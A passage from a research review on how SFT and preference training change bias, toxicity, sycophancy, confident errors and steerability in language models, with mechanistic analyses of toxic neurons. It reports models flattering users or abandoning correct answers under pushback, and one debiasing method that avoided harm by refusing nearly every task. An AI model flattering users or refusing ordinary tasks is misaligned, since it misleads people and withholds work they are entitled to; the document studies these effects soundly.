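| | Untrained | SFT | DPO | SFT, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 14.7 | 14.6 | 10.9 | 14.7 |
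| Pythia 6.9B | 11.3 | 12.5 | 8.0 | 15.5 |
| Llama 7B | 7.0 | 10.2 | 6.8 | 13.6 |
| Llama 13B | 3.9 | 12.3 | 9.5 | 13.1 |

DPO alone narrowed the gap in three of the four cases, though the change was tiny for Llama 7B. SFT followed by DPO, the usual order, widened it in three cases and left it unchanged in the fourth. In Llama 13B, almost all the increase came from SFT. In Llama 7B and Pythia 6.9B, the DPO stage added about 3 points.

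The preference datasets contain insults and contentious debates about transgender people, some of them included to show the model what to refuse. Ovalle and colleagues suggest that a model trained with SFT may copy harmful material from the chosen replies because it has no rejected replies to compare them with. This explanation is consistent with the argument for contrasting chosen and rejected replies, but they did not test it by changing the data.

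The classifier can label a continuation negative even if it isn't an insult, so its labels need careful interpretation. When the researchers read continuations that had turned negative after DPO, they found that many were about hardship or social rejection. In one, a proud bigender person fears that her bosses will fire her if they find out. Such a story can still be harmful if the model produces one every time.

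In the same study, the researchers also measured how DPO changed the probability of supplied stigmatizing sentences, such as one calling a group unfit for professional work. They checked how often DPO raised the probability more, or lowered it less, when the group was gender-diverse. This happened in 51% to 92% of cases, depending on the model, compared with the 50% expected if there were no difference between the groups.

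These results often contradict those from written text. In three of the four cases, doing SFT before DPO widened the gap in written text but lowered the sentence score. Pythia 2.8B with both stages had one of the largest gaps in written text but a sentence score close to 50%. One likely reason is that the sentence score, like the margin, measures change from the reference model. When SFT comes first, the reference model already contains any bias SFT added, so the score doesn't include it.

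### Sycophancy through the stages of training

More recently, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them even when they are wrong. *Don't Blame The Preferences* measures it at every major training stage of three models whose developers have released the intermediate versions. One of its tests, SycEval, counts how often a model gives up a correct answer when the user objects. Another, the opinion test, counts how often the model sides with the user's stated view, with 50% as neutral. A third, ELEPHANT, measures how often the model validates the user, avoids direct guidance or accepts a questionable premise when giving advice.

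| Test and model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval, SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| SycEval, OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval, Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinions, SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinions, OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinions, Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
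| ELEPHANT, SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| ELEPHANT, OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| ELEPHANT, Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised sycophancy by an average of 4.2 points in four of the nine comparisons. It lowered sycophancy in four others and left it unchanged in one, so the average change over all nine is 0.3 points. SFT had much larger effects, raising ELEPHANT scores by 27 to 35 points. In OLMo 3, reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, which came after preference training, added another 11.7 points on opinions.

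This conflicts with the common view that models flatter because people prefer flattering answers, though there is good evidence that people do prefer them. According to Yang and colleagues, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, 2024) found that both people and reward models often prefer a well-written sycophantic answer. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 finding by Myra Cheng and colleagues that users rate sycophantic models as better and trust them more.

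Some of the support comes from the stage-by-stage study. The researchers found a direction in each model's internal activity that corresponds to sycophancy, and confirmed that pushing that activity along it changes the model's answers. In the preference data of all three models, the chosen answers lay further along this direction than the rejected ones, so the pairs reward sycophancy. But the SFT data was about as sycophantic on average and contained 7 to 43 times as many examples, which may be why SFT had more effect.

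Percentage points may also understate the effect of preference training, because the scores were already high. When Tülu 3 went from 84.8% to 92.0% on opinions, its odds of siding with the user doubled. Human preferences could also have shaped the SFT stage indirectly, since much of the SFT data came from larger, preference-trained models. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't trace this influence. Their results are good evidence that the preference stage wasn't the main source of sycophancy in these three small models, but not that human preferences are harmless.

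Preference training can also reduce sycophancy sharply when the pairs target it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues built such pairs from requests for advice about conflicts:

1. The model lists people affected by the user's behaviour and picks the most relevant ones.
2. It writes ten answers, some of them from those people's points of view.
3. A frozen copy of the model judges whether each person, including the user, would accept each answer.
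4. An answer that everyone accepts becomes the chosen one, and an answer that someone vetoes becomes the rejected one.

They then trained the model on these pairs using DPO with a likelihood term. Averaged over four models, endorsement of users who said they meant to cause harm fell by 89%. On posts where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the model sided with the writer 34.1% of the time, down from 75.0%.

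A model that criticized everyone would do well on that test, so the researchers also gave the model each side's account of the same conflict, in which it should support only one party. The share of conflicts in which it cleared both parties fell from 62.9% to 26.6%. The researchers separately counted how often it blamed both. These paired stories serve a similar purpose to BBQ's disambiguated questions. The training and test prompts came from the same datasets, so the results don't show how far the improvement extends beyond those datasets.

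### More confident errors

A model can become less biased while becoming more certain of its mistakes. This matters to developers who use low confidence to decide which answers a person should check. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked models 22,267 factual questions and counted wrong answers with a geometric mean token probability of at least 0.95. In five model families, the instruction-tuned version made 10 to 35 times as many of these confident errors as the base version.

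They also followed the Tülu 3 model through its training. The last column of the table follows from the two before it.

| Stage | Confident and wrong | Confident and right | Share of confident answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.28% | 6.5% | 4% |
| SFT | 1.16% | 13.3% | 8% |
| DPO | 2.79% | 21.3% | 12% |
| Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards | 3.83% | 24.6% | 13% |

Confident errors became more than 13 times as common, and confident correct answers almost four times as common. A confident answer from the final model is therefore about three times as likely to be wrong as one from the base model. That is a serious increase, but smaller than the rise in confident errors alone suggests.

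Huang and colleagues attribute confident errors to the DPO loss, which rewards a wider margin no matter how wide it already is. That can be only part of the cause, since confident errors quadrupled during SFT, which has no such margin. Their experiment with repeated DPO passes is more direct evidence. A Mistral-7B model made 1,615 confident errors before DPO, 1,630 after one pass through the data and 2,409 after eight. Its accuracy fell from 47.6% after the first pass to 43.8% after the eighth.

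Their remedy puts a ceiling on the margin:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(\min(m,\,M_{\max})\big)$$

Once a pair's margin $m$ reaches the ceiling $M_{\max}$, the pair no longer contributes to the model's updates, as with SLiC. The ceiling is lower for prompts on which the reference model was less certain. With the ceiling, the model made 1,559 confident errors after eight passes, and its accuracy stayed at 47.6%. The ceiling made little difference after a single pass, so it mainly protects against the effects of long training.

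To check for this side effect, a developer can ask the model factual questions before and after training and record its accuracy at each level of confidence. Confident errors are too rare in a base model for a small test to measure. At the rate in the table, 1,000 questions would produce about three.

### Losing other points of view

Training towards one kind of answer can also make a model worse at giving another kind when someone asks for it. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, studied this with questions on which reasonable people differ, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave it open. The questions cover six cultural values, each with two opposing sides. For each value, the researchers trained one copy of a model towards each side, then tested it on new questions in three ways:

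- They asked the question without mentioning either view.
- They described one view and told the model to answer according to it.
- They described one view and asked which of two answers expressed it.

Dierking and colleagues found that, as training went on, the models increasingly gave the trained side's answer by default (default collapse) and became less able to follow the opposite view on request (steerability loss). Both effects appeared with SFT, DPO and RLHF and extended to topics missing from the training data. With DPO and RLHF, steerability loss was greater when training constrained the models less tightly to the reference model.

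On most of the questions where a model failed to follow a view, it also failed to recognize which answer expressed that view, so most failures to follow the opposite view did not look like refusals. The researchers took Llama-3.1 models that had almost completely lost both abilities and trained them briefly on recognition questions alone. Recognition and steerability rose above 90% on new questions, while the models mostly kept their trained default. The recognition prompts resembled the steering prompts, so part of this recovery may come from the similar wording.

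Models lost the ability to produce the opposing answer later in free writing than in multiple choice. Some that no longer picked it from a list could still write an argument for it, though further training weakened that ability too.

A model trained against stereotypes might similarly give fewer stereotyped answers but become worse at spotting a stereotype in a job advert or explaining to a teacher why a textbook passage is biased. Dierking and colleagues did not test this, but a developer can adapt their method by showing the model the three possible answers to the office question and asking which one is stereotyped.

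## Checking whether the pattern is gone or only bypassed

Counting outputs can show that toxic or stereotyped answers have become rarer, but not why. Training may have weakened the mechanism that produces those answers, or only made the model less likely to use it. If the mechanism is only bypassed, the pattern could return on other prompts or after more training. Looking inside the model also helps to test the third claim in the popular explanation, that training makes a whole pattern less likely and not only the sentences in the preference pairs.

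### How to trace a pattern through a model

Most language models are transformers. For each token, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, which passes through the layers in turn. Each layer adds something to it, and the final version determines the probabilities of the next token. Part of each layer is an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which contains thousands of neurons and adds

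$$\sum_i m_i\,v_i$$

Here $v_i$ is the value vector of neuron $i$, the fixed direction it writes in, and $m_i$ is its activation, which sets how strongly it writes for a given text.

To find the neurons involved in toxicity, researchers first train a linear probe, a simple classifier that tells toxic from harmless comments using the residual stream. Its weights $W$ point in a direction that stands for toxicity. The contribution of a neuron is its projection onto that direction:

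$$m_i\,v_i\cdot\frac{W}{\|W\|}$$

If a neuron's value vector has a component of 0.5 along the toxicity direction and its activation falls from 2.0 to 1.6, the neuron's contribution along that direction falls from 1.0 to 0.8.

A projection measures what a neuron writes, which may or may not affect the output. Activation patching tests the effect directly:

1. Run the trained model on a set of prompts and record the average activations of the neurons under study.
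2. Run the original model on the same prompts, but set those neurons to the recorded values.
3. Measure how toxic the resulting text is.

If toxicity falls as much as it did after training, the changes in those neurons are enough to explain the effect. If it barely falls, most of the effect comes from changes elsewhere in the model.

### Toxic neurons that stay in place

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, traced how DPO reduces toxicity in GPT-2 Medium, and later in Llama2-7B. They built 24,576 pairs from Wikipedia sentences. In each pair, the chosen answer was GPT-2's ordinary continuation and the rejected one was a continuation steered towards toxicity. They tested the models on 1,199 prompts that tend to provoke extremely toxic text. The average toxicity score fell from 0.45 to 0.21 in GPT-2 and from 0.36 to 0.14 in Llama2. Since the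 test prompts were quite unlike the Wikipedia sentences, DPO must have made more than just the rejected training continuations less likely.

The models' weights, however, had barely changed. The weights before and after training had a cosine similarity above 0.99, where 1 means that they point in exactly the same direction. This was also true of the neurons whose value vectors lie closest to the toxicity direction, many of which promote swear words and insults. These neurons could still promote the same words, but they activated less after training.

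In GPT-2, small changes to many earlier neurons added up to an offset that moved the residual stream away from the region where the toxic neurons activate. Most of the earlier neurons had activations slightly below zero. A negative activation reverses what a neuron writes, so their value vectors had shifted in the opposite direction to the offset. In Llama2, gates control how strongly each neuron writes, and DPO reduced the toxic neurons' activity through both the gates and the values those gates control.

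Lee and colleagues concluded that DPO bypasses the ability to write toxic text instead of removing it. In a further test, they brought GPT-2's toxicity back to its original level and Llama2's about halfway back without retraining either model. They suggest that the penalty for drifting from the reference model explains why DPO's changes were so small and widespread.

### Small shifts across the whole network

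In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) checked this account by training four models on the same pairs. In each model, they selected the 256 neurons that pointed most strongly towards toxicity and replaced their activations with those from the trained model. The table compares the resulting toxicity scores with those from DPO and two broader interventions.

| | GPT-2 Medium | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
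|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| DPO | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |
| Patch the 256 most toxic neurons | 0.465 | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| Patch every neuron that moved away from toxicity | 0.139 | 0.278 | 0.260 | 0.138 |
| Edit 55% of neurons by 1% | 0.203 | 0.241 | 0.216 | 0.125 |

The 256 neurons account for 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2, 16.5% in Mistral and about 3% in the other two models. *Ablation is Not Enough to Emulate DPO*, an earlier workshop version of the study, reported a 31.8% share for deactivated toxic neurons, but that figure came from projections instead of patching.

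Most of the effect came from small shifts across all the MLP neurons. Between 52% and 58% of them moved away from toxicity, and the rest moved towards it. Yang, Sondej and colleagues sorted the neurons that moved away into four groups, by the direction of the value vector and the sign of the activation before DPO.

| Value vector points | Activation before | Change | GPT-2 | Llama | Gemma | Mistral |
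|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards toxicity | Positive | Falls | 7% | 25% | 29% | 30% |
| Towards toxicity | Negative | Falls | 39% | 24% | 21% | 20% |
| Away from toxicity | Positive | Rises | 3% | 25% | 21% | 20% |
| Away from toxicity | Negative | Rises | 51% | 26% | 29% | 30% |

All four changes make the residual stream less toxic. For example, a neuron that points towards toxicity but has a negative activation already pushes the stream away from toxicity, and a more negative activation pushes it further away.

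The four groups sort the neurons but are probably not separate mechanisms. Together they contain every neuron that moved away from toxicity, and each group's share is near a quarter, which is about what random signs would produce. Patching all of these neurons gives stronger evidence. It reproduced 85% of DPO's effect in Llama and 94% in Gemma, and exceeded it in the other two models. Patching can exceed DPO's effect because it leaves out the neurons that moved towards toxicity.

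The researchers then tried to copy the effect without preference training. They took the 55% of neurons most closely aligned with the toxicity probe, lowered the activations of those pointing towards toxicity by 1% of their size and raised the others by the same proportion. This reduced toxicity as much as DPO did in Llama and more than DPO did in the other three models (last row of the toxicity table). However, the models' continuations of Wikipedia sentences became somewhat less like the originals.

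These results support the third claim for toxicity, since the changes act along a direction that many toxic outputs share. But the experiment may favour that finding, because Lee and colleagues used GPT-2's own toxicity probe to steer the rejected answers, so the pairs differed along this direction by design. A single direction is also a simplification. When Yang, Sondej and colleagues used three directions for GPT-2, most neurons pointed towards toxicity on some directions and away from it on others.

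Stereotypes could be harder to trace than toxicity. The toxicity probes correspond mainly to swear words, whereas "the jogger" is an ordinary phrase that is wrong only because the text gives no evidence for it. Yang, Sondej and colleagues expect to find similar groups of neurons for biased and unbiased content but did not test this.

### Internal changes and the decision boundary

If DPO adds nearly the same offset to the residual stream for every prompt, it moves the decision boundary without sharpening it. For two one-token answers, the log-odds depend linearly on the last internal vector, so a fixed offset adds the same amount to the log-odds on every prompt. Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026), in *MetaSteer*, explain when it is reasonable to approximate the offset as fixed, drawing on 2025 work by Raina and colleagues.

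Suppose the log-odds of "unclear" against "jogger" are −0.7 for the office text without evidence and −3 for a version showing that the jogger was more productive.

| Added to the log-odds | "Unclear", no evidence | "Unclear", jogger more productive |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 5% |
| 2 | 79% | 27% |
| 4 | 96% | 73% |

An offset of 2 puts the boundary between the two texts, while an offset of 4 makes the model hedge on both. The gap in their log-odds stays at 2.3 throughout, so the model hasn't become better at distinguishing them.

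The approximation is limited because different pairs of tokens can push in different directions, and for longer answers the linear formula is exact only where the two answers diverge. Jafari and colleagues also used the DPO loss to train small add-on matrices in the model's attention layers, and the resulting shifts varied with the context. Preference training can therefore do more than add a fixed offset, although its effect on toxicity in GPT-2 looks much like one.

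In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) tested whether preference training makes better and worse answers easier to separate inside a model. They trained three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters on UltraFeedback with six methods, then used linear probes to tell chosen from rejected answers. DPO made the answers harder to separate in Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, while KTO and GRPO made them easier.

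Yet these three methods hardly changed the models' scores on MT-Bench, a test in which a judge model rates answers. Llama scored 6.33 out of 10 before training, 6.45 after DPO and 6.31 after KTO. ORPO also made the answers harder to separate in Llama and Qwen, but it sharply lowered their scores, to 2.12 for Llama and from 7.35 to 5.41 for Qwen. So a cleaner internal split was neither necessary nor sufficient for better answers. Im and Li found that DPO pushed groups of persona statements further apart, but their model only had to answer Yes or No, whereas Sinha and colleagues studied long answers that differed in general quality.

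Internal measurements also can't replace tests of behaviour. Patching can show that certain activations reduce toxicity on the tested prompts, but other prompts may trigger the same output through a different mechanism. Surviving toxic neurons show that an ability remains, but not how often the model will use it. If a probe can no longer find the pattern, the information may have moved to another layer or direction. Complete removal also isn't always the right goal, since a model needs some representation of toxicity to recognize it in someone else's text.

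### The argument for dormant bias

*C2PO* (Feng, An and colleagues, 2025) argues that DPO leaves a "dormant bias" because its gradient shrinks as the margin grows. In their account, optimization stops once the model ranks the unbiased answer above the biased one, even if the model is still sensitive to the stereotype.

The gradient shrinks but never reaches zero, and it doesn't drop abruptly when the ranking becomes correct. In the office example, with starting odds of six to one against "cannot tell", the two answers become equally likely at a margin of 0.18. The gradient weight is then 0.46, compared with 0.50 at the start. For the weight to fall to 0.05 at $\beta=0.1$, the odds of "cannot tell" must grow to about six trillion times their starting value. A short training run can leave a bias in place, but the loss doesn't stop the run.

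Their remedy adds a penalty to the logistic loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\lambda\log\sigma(\Delta)+(1-\lambda)\max(0,\,\delta-\Delta)^2$$

Here $\Delta$ is $\beta$ times the difference between the two answers' average log-probabilities per token, and it uses no reference model. The main settings were $\lambda=0.7$, $\delta=1$ and $\beta=0.1$. The table shows how strongly each term pushes as its own version of the margin grows.

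| | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| C2PO, logistic term | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| C2PO, penalty | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |

The penalty roughly triples the push at the start of training and disappears once the gap between the two answers reaches $\delta$. At that point, the tokens of the unbiased answer are about 22,000 times as likely, on average, as those of the biased one. Few real pairs are likely to reach that gap, so the penalty may mainly strengthen the push throughout training.

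For the training data, GPT-4o wrote unbiased reasoning for each prompt and then rewrote it to rely on a named shortcut, such as assuming that a doctor is male. This produced 15,388 pairs. On BBQ's ambiguous questions, Llama-2-13B-Chat reached 97.5% accuracy with C2PO, 50.4% with DPO, and 86.8% with CPO, which combines a logistic contrast with imitation. The gradient from CPO's contrast shrinks as it does in DPO, so the shrinking probably doesn't explain most of DPO's low score. CPO's imitation term or its lack of a reference model may matter more.

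Feng and colleagues also removed one part of C2PO at a time. Their bias score, which measures how much error rates differ between demographic groups, was 6.99 for the full method, 8.14 without the penalty and 10.38 without the logistic term. Both parts reduced bias, but the logistic term, whose gradient shrinks, reduced it more.

C2PO may well be a useful method, but these experiments don't show that DPO leaves a dormant bias, because the researchers measured only outputs. For BBQ, they used only ambiguous questions, on which a model that always hedges gets a perfect score. Testing for a dormant bias would require looking inside the model or checking whether the bias returns later.

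### Whether the effect survives more training

Developers often train a model on one preference after another. In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) tested whether a later round of DPO erases the effect of an earlier one. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on two objectives from each of four datasets, in both orders. They used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices.

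The table tracks the first training objective. All margins compare the model with the original Llama. The last column shows how the same margin changed when the researchers trained the original Llama on the later objective alone.

| Order of training | Margin, after round 1 → round 2 | Pair accuracy | Later objective alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF: harmless, helpful | 0.93 → 0.71 | 67% → 61% | −0.36 |
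| HH-RLHF: helpful, harmless | 0.73 → 0.23 | 66% → 55% | −0.51 |
| HelpSteer2: verbose, coherent | 4.05 → 3.78 | 86% → 80% | −0.36 |
| HelpSteer2: coherent, verbose | 0.93 → 0.72 | 66% → 57% | −0.01 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF: harmless, helpful | 14.07 → 16.93 | 96% → 96% | +1.32 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF: helpful, harmless | 0.62 → 1.23 | 67% → 57% | +0.76 |
| UltraFeedback: instructions, honest | 8.20 → 15.11 | 85% → 88% | +6.15 |
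| UltraFeedback: honest, instructions | 5.33 → 13.11 | 82% → 84% | +7.47 |

In HH-RLHF, training on helpfulness and harmlessness in either order weakened the one learned first, while in UltraFeedback, instruction following and honesty strengthened each other. In PKU-SafeRLHF, harmlessness survived later training on helpfulness, which is the most encouraging result for developers who want to suppress a pattern. But many of the PKU-SafeRLHF pairs contrast a refusal with a plainly unsafe answer, which is an easier distinction than most stereotypes require.

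Bhandari and colleagues looked for a direct conflict between the two objectives by comparing their gradients during the later round. The cosine similarity was close to zero in every run, between −0.007 and 0.028, so they suggest that the losses came from indirect drift. However, they compared gradients on one fixed batch of earlier pairs at only five to eight points in each run, so they could have missed a small but steady conflict. The last column of the table shows that training on the later objective alone changed the earlier objective's margin in the same direction in all eight cases, and often by a similar amount. Much of the apparent forgetting may simply be the effect that the later data would have had on any model.

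Before adding a new round of training, a developer can train a copy of the original model on the new pairs alone, then score it on the old pairs. If the margin on the old pairs falls, the new round may weaken the old effect.

The average margin can rise even when the model gets worse on some pairs. When harmlessness training followed helpfulness training on PKU-SafeRLHF, the average helpfulness margin doubled while pair accuracy fell by 10 points, because large gains on some pairs outweighed losses on others. With the same training order on HH-RLHF, the model lost most on the helpfulness pairs where it had been most confident. These figures come from scoring supplied answers, so a developer also needs to repeat the free-generation tests after each new round of training.

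## Testing on prompts unlike the training data

Developers train on a few thousand pairs but want to change the model's answers to prompts that look nothing like those pairs. New prompts can concern other groups of people, ask for another kind of answer, use different words or come from a different setting. A model can handle one of these changes and fail on another. For example, the model that learned to weigh a source's reliability handled percentages in place of decimals but not frequency counts.

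### From sentence pairs to questions and conversations

BiasFreeBench changes several things at once. Xu and colleagues trained on 8,497 pairs from StereoSet, the dataset with the physicist example. They sampled the pairs so that race, gender, profession and religion appeared about equally often. They then tested the models on two quite different benchmarks:

- BBQ, with 15,678 ambiguous questions about nine types of bias. Age, disability, nationality, physical appearance and sexual orientation are among them, and none of these is a category in the training data.
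- FairMT-Bench, with 10,195 conversations of five turns, many of which lead the model towards a biased reply. Only the last reply counts.

The Bias-Free Score for BBQ is the share of answers that are not stereotyped:

$$\text{BFS}=\frac{n_{\text{reversed}}+n_{\text{unknown}}}{n_{\text{stereotyped}}+n_{\text{reversed}}+n_{\text{unknown}}}$$

The FairMT-Bench score is the share of final replies that a majority of three automatic judges accepted as unbiased or safe. The table gives both scores in percent.

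| | BBQ, untrained | BBQ, SFT | BBQ, DPO | FairMT, untrained | FairMT, SFT | FairMT, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.4 | 52.1 | 58.6 | 76.8 | 82.1 | 82.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 81.2 | 81.2 or 41.2 | 85.9 | 73.3 | 78.7 | 82.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.3 | 44.4 | 43.4 | 58.8 | 65.7 | 59.6 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 53.9 | 46.3 | 60.8 | 66.6 | 68.5 | 71.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B | 46.8 | 43.8 | 53.5 | 77.8 | 71.7 | 85.7 |
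| Qwen3-8B | 50.3 | 40.3 | 45.9 | 79.9 | 81.9 | 83.3 |

The paper gives two different values for Mistral after SFT, and the choice between them decides whether imitation did nothing or halved the score.

DPO raised the FairMT score of all six models, by 0.8 to 8.8 points, although the training data contained no conversations. On BBQ, it helped four models and hurt both Qwen models. General ability barely changed in the four models that Xu and colleagues checked, with accuracy on two reading and reasoning tests moving by at most 2 points.

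Each score in the table comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little. When Xu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1 with DPO on the original mix of StereoSet pairs instead of the balanced one, it scored 2.9 points lower on BBQ and 3.3 points higher on FairMT-Bench. They also used the same learning rate for SFT and DPO, which makes the two methods harder to compare.

### Why a coin flip scores 50

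The Bias-Free Score treats a reversed stereotype as bias-free. On BBQ, a model that names one of the two people at random would score 50, and one that always reverses the stereotype would score 100, even though the text supports neither answer. Xu and colleagues also tried a version that gives "cannot tell" half the weight of a reversed answer, and say that their main conclusions held. On that version, Llama-3.1's score fell from 40.1 to 39.9 after DPO, so the six-point gain it had shown on the original score disappeared.

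The paper also reports how often each model answered "cannot tell" and how often it reversed the stereotype. The last two columns of the next table follow from those figures. All values are percentages before and after DPO.

| | "Cannot tell" | Reversed | Stereotyped | Stereotyped, among answers that name a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.6 → 37.3 | 27.8 → 21.3 | 47.6 → 41.4 | 63 → 66 |
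| Mistral-7B | 70.1 → 78.2 | 11.1 → 7.7 | 18.8 → 14.1 | 63 → 65 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.9 → 10.3 | 33.4 → 33.1 | 55.7 → 56.6 | 63 → 63 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 17.8 → 28.6 | 36.1 → 32.1 | 46.1 → 39.2 | 56 → 55 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B | 14.3 → 24.0 | 32.5 → 29.6 | 53.3 → 46.5 | 62 → 61 |
| Qwen3-8B | 24.5 → 17.3 | 25.7 → 28.6 | 49.8 → 54.1 | 66 → 65 |

Every training pair ranked a reversed stereotype above a stereotype. If that preference had carried over to BBQ, the values in the last column would have clearly fallen. They changed by at most three points, and the largest change was an increase. The four models that improved did so by answering "cannot tell" more often, an answer that appeared in none of the training pairs.

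This is still an improvement on ambiguous questions, where "cannot tell" is correct. But the models did not learn the distinction in the training pairs, at least not in a form that carried over to BBQ. The new answer may have become more likely because DPO made both kinds of confident answer less likely, as happened with the third answer in some of the earlier office examples. It could also reflect a more general caution. Xu and colleagues left out BBQ's disambiguated questions, reasoning that a model relies less on stereotypes when the text contains evidence. Their results therefore can't show whether the models now hedge when the text gives the answer.

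### The conjecture about contrast

Xu and colleagues suggest that DPO outperforms SFT because contrast improves discrimination, but they did not test this. None of the paper's experiments varies the contrast while holding the rest of the training fixed.

The answer counts suggest a simpler explanation for part of DPO's lead. The chosen StereoSet sentences all describe someone confidently, and a model that imitates them learns to be confident too. After SFT, Qwen3-8B answered "cannot tell" only 1.7% of the time, down from 24.5%. Among the answers that named a person, the stereotyped share fell from 66% to 61%, a bigger drop than DPO produced. In DeepSeek-7B, "cannot tell" fell from 17.8% to 0.9% and the stereotyped share from 56% to 54%. By this measure, SFT transferred slightly more of the intended preference than DPO did, but it had a worse Bias-Free Score because it discouraged the correct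 answer, "cannot tell".

StereoSet would allow a direct test of whether the contrast with stereotypes improves performance on BBQ, since each context also has an unrelated third continuation. A developer could train one model with the stereotype as the rejected answer and another with the unrelated continuation, keeping the chosen answers the same. If the two models did equally well, the contrast would not be the cause.

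### Training on gender alone

The most encouraging result in BiasFreeBench is that DPO on gender pairs alone nearly matched DPO on all the training categories, even though the gender set has only 993 pairs and the full balanced set has 8,497. SFT, by contrast, generalized best when trained on every category.

Xu and colleagues suspect that the gender pairs are of higher quality, and suggest that these pairs may also implicitly cover other biases, such as those about social class. A third possibility is that the part of the effect that transfers is mostly a greater readiness to decline, which can apply to a question about age as easily as to one about gender. Im and Li's similarity equation would predict something like this for prompts whose internal vectors share a large component. Xu and colleagues give no answer counts for the gender-only models, so it's unclear which explanation is right.

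### Prompting as a baseline

Prompting usually reduced bias more than training did. In one of the four prompting methods, Xu and colleagues asked the untrained model to think step by step about how to avoid a named kind of bias. All six models scored higher with this method than with DPO on both benchmarks, ranging from 61.9 to 96.1 on BBQ and from 94.4 to 98.6 on FairMT-Bench. The method raised Qwen2.5-7B's BBQ score from 44.3 to 87.2, whereas DPO did not improve it.

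A prompt gives the model information that a trained model doesn't get. On BBQ, for example, the instruction names the relevant type of bias, such as age. Prompting also takes more compute, since step-by-step answers from Llama-3.1 used between eight and nine times as many output tokens as answers after a short warning. The short warning, which took the least compute of the prompts, left Llama's BBQ score almost unchanged at 52.6, so DPO did better than that prompt on Llama.

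Prompting changed the answers in much the same way as DPO did. Step-by-step instructions made "cannot tell" far more common, but 57% to 62% of the answers that still named a person were stereotyped. A prompting baseline therefore needs the same checks for excessive hedging as a trained model.

### Transfer without rejected answers

Good transfer between groups doesn't necessarily require preference pairs. Raj, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Debias It Yourself*, trained models to imitate a procedure for responding to stereotypes. They took five such procedures from social psychology. In one, the model identifies the stereotype, explains why it is unfair and replaces it with a fairer statement. In another, it imagines a person who contradicts the stereotype.

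Each training example has a biased statement in the prompt and a three-step response as the target. This is SFT, because the biased statement never serves as a rejected answer and the loss doesn't lower its probability. Each run sampled 500 such examples and 100 general instructions, and held out a fifth of the total for validation.

To test transfer, the researchers trained on one type of bias, such as gender, and measured the others. They report that training on gender bias with any of the five procedures also reduced types of bias absent from training, by up to 14.8% according to one part of the paper and 14.8 percentage points according to another. On CrowS-Pairs, a test that compares the probabilities of stereotyped and reversed sentences, Llama-3.1-8B starts 15.2 points from the ideal score. A 14.8% reduction would leave it about 13 points away, while a 14.8-point reduction would leave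 it only 0.4 points away.

Across all types of bias, training alone had little effect. Raj and colleagues compared three trained models with their untrained versions on six measures of bias. Of the 18 differences, two were clear improvements, one was a clear deterioration and 15 were too uncertain to classify as either. The large gains came from adding a revision step at test time, in which the model applies one of the procedures to its own first answer. On CrowS-Pairs, Llama-3.1-8B moved 0.7 points closer to the ideal score with training alone, 11.8 points with revision alone and 15.0 points with both. Revision roughly doubles the time per answer.

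The gains also looked different when the models wrote freely. A judge model scored their responses to 50 openings from HONEST, a test of hurtful sentence completions, from 0 to 6 for harm and from 0 to 2 for refusal or deflection.

| Llama-3.1-8B | Harm | Refusal or deflection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.96 | 0.10 |
| Trained | 0.76 | 0.10 |
| Revised | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| Trained and revised | 0.10 | 1.94 |

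The combined method removed almost all the harm by avoiding nearly every task. Training alone reduced harm modestly without adding refusals, so it may be more useful even though its harm score is worse.

Raj and colleagues also include a DPO baseline. For Llama-3.1-8B, it scored 35.5 for bias on BBQ's disambiguated questions, compared with 3.0 for the untrained model and an ideal score of 0. But the paper they cite for this baseline concerns source bias rather than social stereotypes, so the result is weak evidence of how DPO would perform when trained on pairs built against stereotypes.

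### From multiple choice to long answers

A model can learn to pass a multiple-choice test without changing how it treats people in other tasks. Bokkahalli Satish, Henter and Székely (2025) tested this in *Do Bias Benchmarks Generalise?* with three models that take spoken input, where the speaker's voice can reveal gender even when the words don't. In each run, they used SFT, with no rejected answers, to teach the model to always pick the stereotyped, the reversed or the neutral option.

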